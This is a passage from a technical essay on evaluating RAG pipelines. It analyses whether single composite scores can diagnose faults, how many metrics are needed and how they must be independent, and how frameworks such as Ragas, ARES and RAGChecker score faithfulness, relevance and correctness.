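$D$ works because improving the generator lowers it, which means it does not measure overall quality. A score of overall quality should fall when any stage gets worse, so it cannot locate a fault. Suppose a perfect pipeline scores 1, gradually degrading only the retriever lowers the score to 0.6, and gradually degrading only the generator lowers it to 0.7. Because the score is continuous, it passes through every value between 0.7 and 1 in both cases, so a score of 0.8 could come from a fault in either stage alone. The same reasoning applies to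 any continuous score that falls with each fault.

With three stages, even a number designed like $D$ cannot show which stage is faulty, even if at most one is. The number has some value for a pipeline without faults, and each fault must move it away from that value to be detected. It can move only up or down, so at least two of the three faults move it in the same direction. Mild faults of those two kinds will then produce the same numbers.

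The argument against a single score thus survives a weaker definition of diagnosis, but it still depends on three premises:

- The stage qualities can vary independently.
- The score is continuous.
- The purpose of the score is to diagnose faults.

### Stages that improve and worsen together

The cube contains every combination of qualities, including a perfect generator paired with a useless retriever, but real pipelines might occupy only a small part of it. *Communication in the Presence of Noise*, a founding paper of information theory, makes the same observation about signals. Speech has fewer effective dimensions than sound in general because the human voice can produce only some sounds. If retrieval quality completely determined generation quality, all pipelines would lie on a curve, and one score could identify each of them.

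There is some evidence that measures of RAG quality depend on one another. The survey *Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) calls context relevance, faithfulness and answer relevance interdependent, because poor passages often lead to unfaithful and irrelevant answers. *CCRS* (2025) used an LLM judge to score six RAG systems on five properties. It reports an average correlation of 0.756 between answer correctness and information recall, its measure of completeness. *Beyond Arrow* (2026), which studies how to combine benchmark results into a ranking, cites evidence that language models' results often vary along only a few dimensions, and sometimes almost entirely along one.

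A correlation below 1 does not make a complete metric possible, because the states then fill a band instead of a curve, and a path can still go around a missing point in a band, however thin. But the narrower the band, the smaller the practical loss. If retrieval and generation quality never differed by more than 0.1, an average of 0.7 would place both between 0.65 and 0.75, which is precise enough for most purposes.

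The correlation in *CCRS* is too low for that kind of precision. If two scores have the same spread and correlate at $r$, the gap between them varies $\sqrt{1-r}$ times as much as it would without correlation. For $r = 0.756$ this is 0.49, so about half the variation remains. Correctness and completeness are also closely related, and the same judge graded both, which may have raised the correlation. *CCRS* found that another of its properties, consistency with the context, was more distinct from the rest.

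Correlations across working systems are also a poor guide to broken ones. Retriever and generator quality may tend to go together because good developers build both well. But if a developer replaces the generator with a cheaper model, generation gets worse while the retriever stays the same. The correlation is therefore least reliable when one component is faulty, which is when a diagnosis is needed.

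In Muthyam's experiment, retrieving five chunks instead of two raised the retrieval score but made the answers worse. The average of the retrieval and answer scores would have risen slightly, from 0.618 to 0.630, hiding the decline. The premise that the scores vary independently is therefore reasonable for finding faults. It is weaker for comparing many language models on many similar tests, where one number may capture most of the differences.

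### Interleaved digits, labels and repeated tests

A single score can encode any number of qualities if it is allowed to change abruptly when a quality changes slightly. Shannon describes a method from the mathematician Georg Cantor that combines two numbers by alternating their digits. With this method, a retrieval quality of 0.93 and a generation quality of 0.57 become 0.9537. Anyone who knows the rule can recover both, so the metric is diagnostically complete, at least for qualities with two decimal places.

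Guo dismisses discontinuous scores as "operationally useless" because small changes in quality can produce large jumps. The interleaved number does behave this way. If retrieval improves from 0.89 to 0.90 while generation stays at 0.57, the score rises from 0.8597 to 0.9507. Very different pipelines can also get nearly the same score. Retrieval of 0.90 with generation of 0.00 gives 0.9000, while retrieval of 0.89 with generation of 0.99 gives 0.8999. Rounded to three decimal places, both scores are 0.900, which makes a useless generator indistinguishable from an almost perfect one.

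The interleaved number is therefore useless as a measure of quality. It works well as a record of two measurements, but only because it is two scores printed as one. It also needs twice as many digits, and this would be true whether or not the rule for combining the scores were continuous. If two qualities are each scored from 0 to 1 with two decimal places, each has 101 possible values, which makes 10,201 combinations. A single score with two decimal places has only 101 values, so many combinations must share a score under any rule.

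Real metrics are not perfectly continuous either. An answer with four claims can only have a Ragas faithfulness score of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. But over a thousand such answers, changing the verdict on one claim moves the mean by only 0.00025. The theorem therefore describes averages over a test set well, but describes scores for single answers poorly.

A label avoids the theorem in a different way, because it is not a point on a scale. Muthyam records a retrieval failure if none of the retrieved chunks comes from the right paragraph, and a generation failure if evidence containing the answer is available but the generated answer doesn't match the reference. Both cases score zero on exact match, a common measure of correctness, but the first label suggests a problem with the search or the index, and the second suggests a problem with the prompt or the model.

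Muthyam has to check both the retrieved chunks and the answer to assign the label, so the single label depends on two measurements. The method also leaves some faults hidden, because when the retriever fails, it does not show whether the generator would have answered correctly from the right passages. Over a test set, the evaluator reports the share of questions with each label, which is again more than one number.

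An engineer can also use the same metric twice. Suppose a system's answers score 0.5 for correctness, and the engineer measures correctness again after giving the generator hand-picked passages that contain the answers. If the score rises to 0.9, most of the fault lay in retrieval. If it stays at 0.5, the generator needs attention. The theorem does not rule this out, because it limits what an engineer can infer from one value, and the comparison uses two. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (2026) makes a similar recommendation for AI agents. A benchmark score belongs to a whole configuration of model, tools and surrounding software, so a claim about the model alone requires further tests, such as running several models with several versions of the software.

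### Decisions that need one number

Guo accepts that a single score can be adequate for deciding whether to release a system. The decision has only two outcomes, so it can be made without knowing the quality of every stage. "Accept if the Ragas score is above 0.8" can be a valid rule, even though an engineer could not tell from a score of 0.7 what to fix.

The formula still has to suit the decision. If users need at least 0.7 from both stages, an average with a threshold of 0.75 would wrongly release a pipeline at (1, 0.6) and wrongly block one at (0.74, 0.74). The minimum of the two qualities, with a threshold of 0.7, gets both decisions right. This single continuous score is enough for the release decision, even though it cannot identify the weaker stage.

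Choosing between systems also requires one ordering. Suppose system A has a faithfulness of 0.9 and a relevance of 0.5, while system B has 0.6 and 0.7. Neither is better on both, so the separate scores do not settle which one to buy. With a weight of $w$ on faithfulness and $1-w$ on relevance, A scores higher when

$$0.9w + 0.5(1-w) > 0.6w + 0.7(1-w)$$

which is true when $w$ is above 0.4. A law firm that has to justify every statement might choose 0.7 and buy A. The operator of a general help desk might choose 0.3 and buy B. Both would be using the composite score sensibly, since the weight expresses what each of them needs.

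Statisticians have long argued about such scores for countries, including the United Nations' Human Development Index. The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), by the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, lists points on both sides. A composite is easier to interpret than a long list of indicators, makes progress over time easier to follow, and helps inform the public. Critics object mainly that the weights are arbitrary. The handbook agrees that weights are "essentially value judgements", but does not reject composites for this reason as long as the whole process is transparent. Keeping the scores separate does not avoid this judgement, because anyone who chooses between A and B still has to decide how much relevance they would give up for more faithfulness.

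Equal weights are also a choice, and they can unintentionally count one quality several times if several indicators measure nearly the same thing. An equally weighted average of precision, recall, F1 and faithfulness would give three quarters of the weight to agreement with the reference answer. But the handbook warns against removing indicators merely because they correlate. In one European index, the share of firms that used the internet and the share that had a website correlated at 0.88 in 2003, but the two may still reflect different aspects of how firms adopt technology.

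How scores are combined also determines how far a strength can make up for a weakness. In an equally weighted average, a gain of 0.1 on one property always cancels a loss of 0.1 on another. The harmonic mean penalizes uneven scores, so it gives (0.9, 0.5) a score of 0.64 and (0.7, 0.7) a score of 0.70, although their averages are equal. *PRISM-VLM* (2026), a benchmark for small models that process images and text, uses the harmonic mean for this reason. A small change in a component with score $s$ affects the harmonic mean in proportion to $1/s^2$, so improving a component at 0.5 raises it 3.24 times as much as the same small improvement to one at 0.9.

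The choice of formula affected individual models more than the ranking as a whole. In *PRISM-VLM*, switching between the arithmetic and harmonic means moved some of the 42 models by up to ten places, but the rank correlation with the original ranking stayed at 0.94 or higher under every combination method tested. It fell to 0.89 only when one component was left out. Any of these rankings could be used to find a group of strong candidates, but a claim that one model is fifth and another twelfth may depend on the formula.

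An evaluator can avoid numerical weights by comparing systems in pairs and counting each metric as one vote, but the votes may not produce a ranking. Suppose one metric ranks three systems A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three metrics place A above B, two place B above C, and two place C above A. *Beyond Arrow* identifies conditions under which majority voting avoids such cycles. One is that the systems can be arranged in a line so that each metric ranks one position highest and ranks systems lower the further they are from it in either direction. This condition is weaker than perfect correlation, because the highest-ranked position can differ between metrics.

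A ranking made for one purpose may not serve another. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* distinguishes a score for success on a benchmark's tasks from a score for usefulness, which also accounts for cost or delay. The same test run can support both scores, but they may rank the systems differently.

The handbook also warns that a composite may hide serious failings and make the right remedy harder to find, which is close to Guo's objection. It attributes this danger to a lack of transparency. But publishing the formula is not enough, because an engineer who knows that 0.7 is the average of two scores still cannot tell (0.9, 0.5) from (0.5, 0.9). Publishing the components alongside the composite solves the problem. Engineers can then use the composite to choose which system to release and the components to find what to repair.

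### From stages to faithfulness, relevance and correctness

The theorem is about points in a cube, so it is not specific to RAG and would apply equally to the engine and brakes of a car. Guo's coordinates represent the quality of each pipeline stage, whereas faithfulness, relevance and correctness are properties of the answer. For example, a fault in the documents, the retriever or the generator can reduce correctness.

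Applying the theorem to these constructs requires replacing the stage qualities with the three construct values and showing that those values can vary in more than one dimension. Suppose a long answer is scored claim by claim, with faithfulness as the share of claims that the context supports, relevance as the share that bear on the question, and accuracy as the share that are true. If the context is partly false, a claim can have any combination of these three properties. A writer could therefore mix claims to produce almost any three shares, so the possible scores fill a three-dimensional cube.

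Faithfulness and accuracy are logically linked, since claims that follow from a true context must be true. If the whole context is true, accuracy cannot be lower than faithfulness. This excludes half of the cube, but the other half is still three-dimensional. Plotted against each other, faithfulness and accuracy now fill a triangle instead of a square. Removing a point from the middle of a triangle leaves it in one piece, so the proof still holds. Even if accuracy always equalled faithfulness, relevance could vary separately, which would leave two dimensions.

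Completeness, the other half of correctness, adds a similar link, because an answer that contains everything the question requires must also address the question. This too rules out some combinations of values, but it doesn't force the rest onto a curve.

For a single short answer with yes-or-no verdicts, the theorem does not apply, because there are only eight combinations. The plain average still confuses some of them, but a different set of weights does not. With $F$, $R$ and $C$ equal to 1 or 0 for faithfulness, relevance and correctness, the score

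$$\frac{4F + 2R + C}{7}$$

is different for every combination. "150 euros" scores 6/7 and "180 euros" scores 3/7, and each score identifies its verdicts. The code stops working when someone averages it over a test set. A system whose answers are always faithful but never relevant or correct has a mean of 4/7. So does a system whose answers are always relevant, faithful half of the time and never correct.

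Even exact values for faithfulness, relevance and correctness may not locate the fault. The answer "150 euros" is faithful, relevant and wrong whether the company never uploaded the new travel policy or the retriever chose the old version over the new one. Fixing the first problem requires uploading the new policy, while fixing the second requires a better retriever. To tell which problem occurred, someone has to check whether the collection contains the new policy, because none of the three scores measures that.

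## How many metrics are needed, and what makes them independent

According to the third part of Guo's theorem, a complete diagnosis of a pipeline with $k$ stages needs at least $k$ metrics, and $k$ metrics are enough if their gradients are linearly independent almost everywhere. The minimum is right, but the claim that $k$ such metrics are enough is too strong, because two metrics can meet the gradient condition and still give the same scores to pipelines with opposite faults.

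### Fewer metrics than stages

Guo proves the minimum with calculus, which requires metrics that change smoothly. A classical result, the Borsuk–Ulam theorem, covers every continuous metric and gives a stronger conclusion. It implies, for example, that at any moment two opposite points on the Earth's surface have the same temperature and the same air pressure, provided both vary continuously. The theorem holds for the surface of a cube as well as a sphere.

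The possible states of a three-stage pipeline form a cube. Two points on its surface are opposite if each quality $q$ in one is $1-q$ in the other, as with (1, 0.2, 0.6) and (0, 0.8, 0.4). By the theorem, for any two continuous metrics there is at least one opposite pair whose states score the same on both metrics. Every point on the surface has a coordinate equal to 0 or 1, so some stage is perfect in one of these states and useless in the other. For example, suppose the stages are retrieval, re-ranking and generation, and the metrics are the average of all three qualities and the quality of generation alone. The states (1, 0, 0.5) and (0, 1, 0.5) both score 0.5 on each metric, although the first needs a new re-ranker and the second a new retriever.

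The same argument applies to $k-1$ metrics and $k$ stages. There are always two pipelines that differ as much as possible in at least one stage but that an engineer cannot distinguish using these metrics.

### Independent gradients that still confuse two faults

The gradient of a metric lists how fast its score changes as each stage improves. Let $r$ be retrieval quality and $g$ generation quality. The average $(r+g)/2$ has the gradient (0.5, 0.5), because an improvement of 0.01 in either stage raises the score by 0.005. Two gradients are linearly independent if neither is a multiple of the other. A metric with the gradient (0.4, 0.4) responds to the two stages in the same proportions as the average, so it adds no information, but one with the gradient (0.2, 0.8) does.

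If the gradients at a state are independent, any small change to the pipeline changes at least one score, so the scores distinguish that state from nearby ones. Guo proves this local result and then concludes that $k$ metrics are sufficient in general, which does not follow. *Characterizing injectivity of classes of maps via classes of matrices* (2019) explains that even gradients that are independent everywhere guarantee different scores only for nearby states, and that further conditions are needed to rule out identical scores for distant states.

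Two simple metrics show the gap:

$$M_1 = \frac{r+g}{2} \qquad M_2 = \frac{r+g+\tfrac{1}{2}(r-g)^2}{2}$$

The gradient of $M_2$ is $\left(\frac{1+r-g}{2}, \frac{1-r+g}{2}\right)$. Neither entry is ever negative, so $M_2$, like $M_1$, never falls when a stage improves. The two gradients are independent except where $r = g$, which is only a diagonal line across the square of possible states, so the metrics satisfy Guo's condition. But exchanging the values of $r$ and $g$ changes neither score:

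| Pipeline | $r$ | $g$ | $M_1$ | $M_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good retrieval, poor generation | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Poor retrieval, good generation | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Equal quality | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

$M_2$ does add information, because $M_2 - M_1$ equals $(r-g)^2/4$. A difference of 0.04, for example, means that the stages are 0.4 apart. Knowing both scores narrows the possible states from a line to two, but an engineer still can't tell which stage to repair.

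### Metrics that do identify the stage

Two metrics remove the ambiguity if one rises strictly with $r$ and doesn't depend on $g$, and the other rises strictly with $g$ when $r$ is fixed. The retrieval score then determines $r$, and for that $r$ only one value of $g$ gives the generation score. For example, if the metrics are $r$ and $(r+g)/2$, scores of 0.5 and 0.7 can only come from $r = 0.5$ and $g = 0.9$. The generation metric can therefore depend on $r$ as well as $g$. In a longer pipeline, each stage's metric can depend on earlier stages, as long as it doesn't depend on later ones.

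El Kassimi, Fourati and Alouini (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Reliable Interpretation of Radio Regulations*, used a pair of this kind. They scored the retriever by comparing its passages with the passage each question came from, without looking at the answer. Separately, they counted correct answers to multiple-choice questions. Retrieval accuracy reached 97% in the best configuration. GPT-4o answered 70.9% correctly with retrieval and 59.0% without it. If the 97% also applied to the run that produced the 70.9%, failed retrieval could explain at most 3 of the 29 percentage points of wrong answers.

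The retrieval figure is probably too high, though. A retrieved text passes if it shares enough words with the right passage in the same order, and a longer text will share more of them by chance. The best configuration retrieved seven chunks of 700 words each. The separation between the metrics is sound, but a retrieval metric that passes inadequate passages will make the generator look worse than it is.

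The condition also fails if the second metric no longer depends on $g$. Suppose correctness is $r \times g$, because the generator can answer only when retrieval succeeds. When $r = 0$, correctness is 0 for every generator. When $r = 0.1$, an error of 0.01 in the correctness score becomes an error of 0.1 in the estimate of $g$. A very poor retriever therefore makes the generator hard to assess.

Sometimes no available metric depends on one stage alone. Dual-energy computed tomography has the same problem. It measures a patient with two X-ray spectra to work out the amounts of two materials, such as bone and water, but each reading rises with either material. Bal and Terzioglu (2020), in *Uniqueness criteria in multi-energy CT*, proved that the two readings determine both amounts if their gradients are independent at every point of the rectangle of possible amounts. The proof relies on the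 readings rising strictly with both materials, not on the physics of X-rays, so it also applies to two smooth metrics that rise strictly with both stages. For such metrics, replacing "almost everywhere" with "everywhere" makes Guo's claim correct. $M_1$ and $M_2$ fail this stricter condition on the diagonal.

Bal and Terzioglu note that with three or more measurements, independence everywhere is not always enough to identify the state, so they use a stricter condition due to Gale and Nikaidô. That condition holds, for example, if in every possible state each metric rises with its own stage and responds more strongly to that stage than to all the others combined. A retrieval metric with rates of 0.6 for retrieval, 0.2 for re-ranking and 0.1 for generation would meet this requirement. The requirement is similar to Campbell and Fiske's discriminant validity, but it specifies how much the other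 stages can influence a metric. It is sufficient but not necessary, so metrics that fail it may still identify the state.

### Three stages, five stages and five constructs

The number of metrics the theorem requires depends on how many stages the system is divided into. Guo first divides a compliance assistant into three stages, which are retrieval, augmentation (assembling the context) and generation, so it needs at least three metrics. Guo also divides the same assistant into five stages, which are query rewriting, first retrieval, re-ranking, synthesis of the evidence and generation, so it then needs at least five. A sensible division has one stage for each part that a team can repair separately. If one supplier provides retrieval and re-ranking as a single service that the team can only accept or replace, splitting them adds a metric without giving the team another decision to make.

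Stages are not constructs, but Guo proposes five constructs and describes them as matching the pipeline one to one. The match is loose:

| Construct | What it covers | Parts that affect it |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval adequacy | The information is sufficient, current and suitably detailed | Document collection and retriever |
| Context integration fidelity | Assembling the context loses nothing and leaves no conflicts | Context assembly |
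| Generation groundedness | The claims follow from the context by valid reasoning | Mainly the generator |
| Answer utility | The answer meets the user's need | Every part |
| Conflict resolution quality | The system detects and resolves conflicts between sources | Several parts |

A low retrieval adequacy score could come from the documents or from the retriever. Conflict resolution quality combines separate scores for detecting conflicts, resolving them and judging confidence, so Guo's own objection to single scores applies to it.

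### Factor analysis of human ratings

Guo tested whether people could rate four of these constructs separately, leaving out conflict resolution. Two annotators scored 500 items from Natural Questions, and their agreement was 0.79, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Guo then applied confirmatory factor analysis to their ratings.

Factor analysis explains correlations between ratings in terms of a smaller number of hidden qualities, called factors. If ratings of an answer's spelling, grammar and punctuation rise and fall together, one factor, such as care in writing, may account for all three. In confirmatory factor analysis, the researcher decides beforehand which ratings belong to which factor, then checks how closely the resulting model reproduces the correlations in the data.

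One measure of how well it does so is the comparative fit index (CFI). *Scale length does matter* gives the formula:

$$\text{CFI} = 1 - \frac{\chi^2_M - df_M}{\chi^2_0 - df_0}$$

Here $\chi^2_M$ measures the mismatch between the model and the data, and the degrees of freedom $df_M$ are roughly the mismatch expected by chance if the model is correct. The subscript 0 marks the same quantities for a model in which no ratings correlate. A CFI of 0.93 means that the researcher's model has 7% as much mismatch beyond chance as the model with no correlations.

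| Model | CFI | Excess mismatch left |
|---|---|---|
| Four factors | 0.93 | 7% |
| Three factors (context integration and groundedness merged) | 0.81 | 19% |
| One factor | 0.62 | 38% |

Whether 0.93 is good depends on the convention. *Polish adaptation of multisource assessment of children’s social competence* describes an older threshold of 0.90 and a later one near 0.95. *Why we need to abandon fixed cutoffs for goodness-of-fit indices* argues from simulations that no single threshold suits all data, and reports one case where 0.813 was appropriate. Comparing the models is therefore more informative than the value itself. Merging two of the constructs leaves nearly three times as much mismatch, and treating all four as one general quality leaves more than five times as much.

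A model can have a high CFI even when it wrongly ignores that some ratings respond to two factors at once, which is the fault most relevant to construct conflation. *What are the consequences of ignoring cross-loadings in bifactor models?* found that the index usually stayed above 0.95 in such cases. It studied models with one general factor alongside the specific ones, a different structure from Guo's, so the finding may apply only partly here.

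No two of the four constructs correlated above 0.47. Guo adds that more than 78% of each construct's variance is unique, or not shared with the others. That figure is almost exactly $1 - 0.47^2$, so it seems to come from comparing the constructs only two at a time. If every pair correlated at 0.47, the other three constructs together would predict 34% of the variation in each, leaving 66% unique, which is still substantial.

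These results show that people given separate definitions can produce separable ratings, but not that automatic metrics are equally separable. On the same 500 items, the faithfulness and relevance scores from Ragas correlated at 0.71.

### Low correlation is a different condition

Guo recommends using factor analysis to check that metrics are independent, with every pairwise correlation below 0.5. But metrics can have low correlation without having independent gradients, and vice versa.

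The metrics $r$ and $(r+g)/2$ together identify both qualities exactly. If retrieval and generation vary independently and by the same amount across a set of pipelines, these metrics correlate at $1/\sqrt{2}$, or 0.71, and would fail Guo's check. This correlation happens to equal the one for Ragas, so a value of 0.71 does not by itself prove that two metrics cannot separate two faults.

Conversely, suppose a team gives its retriever an easy test, passed when $r$ is above 0.1, and a hard test, passed when $r$ is above 0.9. Across pipelines whose retrieval quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1, the two results correlate at only 0.11. They easily pass Guo's check, even though neither depends on the generator.

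Unlike a gradient, which is a property of the metric, a correlation also depends on the sample. In the study by Rehman and colleagues, the human ratings did not vary for two of the three documents, so no metric could have correlated with them. Guo's sample is also limited because it compares individual answers, while the theorem is about the qualities of whole pipelines.

A more direct test is to make one stage worse at a time and record how much each metric changes. The test needs repeating with different settings of the other stages, because the stages may interact. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) found that some techniques reinforced each other when combined while others overlapped or interfered, so gains measured one stage at a time did not reliably add up. A metric's response to the retriever may likewise depend on how strong the generator is.

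### What each pair of texts can measure

An evaluator with a question, a context, an answer and a reference answer can compare six pairs of texts. El Kassimi and colleagues summarise Auepora, a framework by Yu and colleagues that covers five of them. Comparing the sixth pair, the question and the reference answer, checks the test itself.

| Texts compared | What the comparison can measure |
|---|---|
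| Question and context | Context relevance, sufficiency |
| Question and answer | Answer relevance |
| Context and answer | Faithfulness |
| Context and reference | Whether the context contains the required information (context recall) |
| Answer and reference | Correctness |
| Question and reference | Whether the reference answers the question |

Metrics that compare the context with the question or the reference do not use the generated answer. In a system that retrieves once and then writes, the generator cannot affect their scores, so any of them can serve as the metric that depends on retrieval alone. This is no longer true if the generator also writes search queries, because a better generator may then obtain a better context.

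Using several metrics does not ensure that they cover the right pairs of texts. The R package by Rehman and colleagues stores all four texts and computes four metrics: context precision, context recall, faithfulness and answer relevance, but none of them compares the answer with the reference. Suppose the retriever returns both the new travel policy, with a limit of 180 euros, and the old one, with a limit of 150. If the generator answers "150 euros", context recall is perfect because the new policy is present, and faithfulness is perfect if the judge accepts support from any one passage. Context precision and answer relevance can be high too, so a wrong answer may score very well on all four metrics.

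The table also omits what else the collection contains and whether the generator used the context. No comparison of these texts can establish either.

### Metrics for finding a fault

For debugging, a team needs a measurement after each part that it can repair. A reference answer allows four such checks, each a share of the test questions:

1. The collection contains the current answer.
2. The retrieved passages contain it.
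3. The text in the generator's prompt contains it.
4. The generated answer is correct.

No check is affected by later stages of the pipeline. If the shares are 0.95, 0.92, 0.70 and 0.66, the largest loss occurs between retrieval and the prompt, so the team should look at re-ranking or truncation before replacing the generator.

Muthyam's results include a loss of this kind. With five chunks, for at least 3.8% of questions, the search found the right paragraph but the context lacked the answer text, possibly because the program had cut the paragraph in the wrong place.

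Faithfulness belongs in the debugging set as a fifth metric because the final check can miss a fault. A generator that recalls "180 euros" gets the question right even if retrieval failed, but low faithfulness exposes this case. Faithfulness also helps when the prompt contained the right answer but the generator gave a wrong one. An unsupported answer suggests that the generator ignored the context, while a supported one suggests that it used the wrong passage.

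Tuning a pipeline by its retrieval score alone could leave answers with weak support, and tuning by faithfulness alone could hide poor retrieval. In *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality*, the embedding model and re-ranking were among the choices that most affected retrieval quality. Faithfulness depended mostly on query augmentation, which changes what the retriever finds, and on a gate that filters or verifies the evidence before generation.

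### Metrics for approving a release

Deciding whether to release a system does not require finding which stage failed, so the team needs one metric for each promise to the user rather than one for each stage. If the team promises right answers with checkable sources, it needs to measure correctness and faithfulness, with faithfulness scored under the strict rule that rejects claims the context does not mention. It also needs separate refusal rates for answerable and unanswerable questions. Answer relevance adds less, because an answer that contains everything in the reference already addresses the question, although it may also contain padding.

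A team that relies on faithfulness alone can approve the wrong system. In Bal and Puhan's biomedical study, a release threshold of 0.95 on the looser rule would have excluded all five retrieval systems and let through the one that received no documents. They conclude that evaluators must read faithfulness alongside answer relevancy. Adding a threshold of 0.6 on answer relevancy would have excluded the system without documents. But the answer "150 euros" would still pass on both metrics, so a team without reference answers also has to check whether its sources are current.

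Human scores can provide a single overall standard for a release. *Evaluating RAG Metrics in Applied Contexts* defined one that combined factuality and relevance, and the two sets of human scores correlated at 0.85, which is enough agreement to make it a dependable standard for overall quality. It does not help validate a metric of factuality alone, because a metric could match the combined scores by detecting relevance.

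### Metrics for auditing citations

Someone auditing citations has to check whether each cited passage supports its sentence, whether the sentence came from that passage, and whether any claim lacks a citation. Faithfulness to the whole context is too coarse a measure for this, because a sentence may be supported by one passage but cite another.

Checking whether a passage supports a sentence and finding which passage the sentence came from also require different tools, because a scorer that does well at one can do badly at the other. Ding and colleagues tested how often several scorers could match a sentence to its source passage in ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions with long answers. Similarity of meaning found the right passage in 93% of cases, word overlap in 78%, and an off-the-shelf entailment model in 59%. On judging support for short claims, models trained for entailment or support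 had done much better than surface measures. One likely reason for the reversal is that sentences in ASQA often combine several passages, so no single passage entails the whole sentence.

Even a close match in meaning between the answer and the context does not prove that the model relied on the context. No metric computed only from the question, context and answer can detect that reliance, so adding more metrics of this kind does not help.

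The auditor therefore has to change the context. Guo reports a precision of 87.2% for removing a passage and measuring the effect on the claim, compared with 70.4% for the best method based on correlations inside the model. (The thesis's text puts the lead at 18.9 points, but these figures give 16.8.) Removing five passages one at a time takes six runs, one with the full context and one with each passage removed. This can still miss reliance when passages repeat each other. If two passages both give the limit as 180 euros, removing either one may leave the answer unchanged, and the auditor has to remove both to see an effect. Testing every combination of the five passages would take 31 runs in addition to the original.

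## Frameworks that score the constructs separately

Teams rarely have to build their own metrics, because several published frameworks score faithfulness, relevance and correctness separately. The frameworks differ in which texts they compare and whether they need a reference answer. Most still have at least one metric that combines two constructs.

### Scoring without a reference answer

The toolkit TruLens introduced the RAG Triad, according to *RAGChecker*. In the triad, context relevance compares the context with the question, groundedness compares the answer with the context, and answer relevance compares the answer with the question. TruLens gets these scores by prompting a language model or running an entailment model. It checks groundedness one statement at a time, but gives a single grade for answer relevance.

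The triad has no score for correctness, so the outdated answer "150 euros" can get full marks on all three scores.

Ragas scores the same three constructs and adds metrics that need a reference answer, such as context recall and answer correctness. *RAGChecker* describes answer correctness as combining factual overlap with the reference answer and similarity of meaning to it. If the reference is "The limit is 180 euros", the answer "The limit is 150 euros" has little or no factual overlap but almost the same wording, so it would still earn some credit. Early releases of Ragas also reported the harmonic mean of the separate metrics as a single "ragas score", so a low score did not by itself show which metric was responsible.

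### ARES and its trained judges

Ragas uses the same prompts for every collection of documents. *ARES* (Saad-Falcon, Potts and colleagues, 2023) instead trains a small judge for each of the three constructs on the documents that the system searches. It works in three stages and needs a set of passages, at least five sample questions with answers, and about 150 or more human-labelled examples.

1. A language model writes questions and answers from the passages. These serve as positive examples, and ARES adds negative ones, such as mismatched passages and contradictory answers.
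2. ARES trains three classifiers on the examples. Each classifier reads a question, a passage and an answer, and returns yes or no for its own construct.
3. The classifiers judge a large sample of the system's answers, and the human labels correct the resulting averages.

The third stage uses prediction-powered inference. For a simple average, this method takes the judge's pass rate on the unlabelled answers and corrects it by adding the human pass rate minus the judge's pass rate on the labelled examples. Suppose the judge passes 80% of several thousand unlabelled answers. On the labelled examples, it passes 82%, while people pass 76%. The judge's pass rate is 6 points too high on those examples, so the corrected estimate is 74%. The method also gives a confidence interval. On real systems, the 95% intervals were on average 7.4 percentage points wide for context relevance and 6.1 for answer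 relevance.

The ARES correction adjusts the average score but leaves individual verdicts unchanged. On one set of dialogue answers, the faithfulness judge was right only 62.5% of the time, but ARES estimated that 47.8% of the answers were faithful, close to the true figure of 45.8%. An engineer could use such a judge to help compare systems, but could not rely on it to find the answers that need repair. ARES uses the same labelled set for all the systems it compares, so the correction depends on the judge making similar mistakes on each.

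Training a separate judge for each construct does not guarantee that the judges measure different things. ARES uses the same two kinds of negative example for faithfulness and answer relevance. One kind is an answer written for another passage, which is usually both unfaithful and irrelevant. The other is an answer that contradicts the passage, such as "200 euros" for the hotel limit. This answer addresses the question, but ARES trains the relevance judge to reject it. Neither kind includes a faithful answer that does not address the question, such as "Staff book hotels through the travel desk". The synthetic data therefore do not train the two judges to give different verdicts. ARES also uses human labels to decide when to stop training and to correct the averages afterwards. These labels can separate the reported scores, but they do little to separate the verdicts on single answers.

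An evaluation example in the ARES paper shows how far answer relevance has moved towards correctness. The question is where the stepfather in a film lived before two murders. The passage places him in an institution in Puget Sound, Washington, and the scored answer is "Los Angeles". ARES labels its answer relevance as 0, although the answer, while wrong, addresses the question by naming a place.

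Saad-Falcon and colleagues also wrote prompts for a GPT-3.5 judge, which they used for comparison. In the prompts for most of the datasets, the criterion for context relevance is whether the document is "sufficient for answering the question". For a set of dialogues, it is only whether the document is relevant. To count as relevant, an answer must address every aspect of the question and provide "only correct information from the document". A "no" could therefore mean that the answer is off the subject, incomplete or unfaithful.

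### RAGChecker and a worked case

RAGChecker requires a reference answer, which lets it show which supported claims are wrong. It provides a single F1 score, based on the precision and recall of claims, for people choosing between systems, and two retriever scores and six generator scores for developers looking for faults.

All the scores come from splitting answers into claims and checking entailment. They depend on two definitions: a claim in the system's answer is correct if it follows from the reference answer, and a passage is relevant if at least one claim in the reference answer follows from it.

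Suppose an answer contains ten claims:

| Claims | Number | In the reference answer | In the context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and supported | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Correct but unsupported | 1 | Yes | No |
| Wrong, from relevant passages | 2 | No | Yes |
| Wrong, from an irrelevant passage | 1 | No | Yes |
| Wrong and unsupported | 1 | No | No |

Precision and five of the generator scores divide a count of these claims by ten:

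| Metric | Claims it counts | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | All correct claims | (5 + 1)/10 = 0.6 |
| Faithfulness | All supported claims | (5 + 2 + 1)/10 = 0.8 |
| Relevant noise sensitivity | Wrong claims found in relevant passages | 2/10 = 0.2 |
| Irrelevant noise sensitivity | Wrong claims found in irrelevant passages | 1/10 = 0.1 |
| Hallucination | Wrong claims found in no passage | 1/10 = 0.1 |
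| Self-knowledge | Correct claims found in no passage | 1/10 = 0.1 |

Three of the claims that count toward the faithfulness score of 0.8 are wrong, which is more than a third of the claims the context supports. Ragas would also give this answer a faithfulness of 0.8, and that score would not reveal the three errors. The noise sensitivity scores count them separately and show what kind of passage each came from.

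Faithfulness, hallucination and self-knowledge always add up to 1, because every claim is either supported (faithfulness), unsupported and wrong (hallucination), or unsupported and correct (self-knowledge). Precision, the two noise sensitivities and hallucination also add up to 1 for this answer. Their sum would be higher if a wrong claim appeared in both a relevant and an irrelevant passage, because it would count towards both noise sensitivities.

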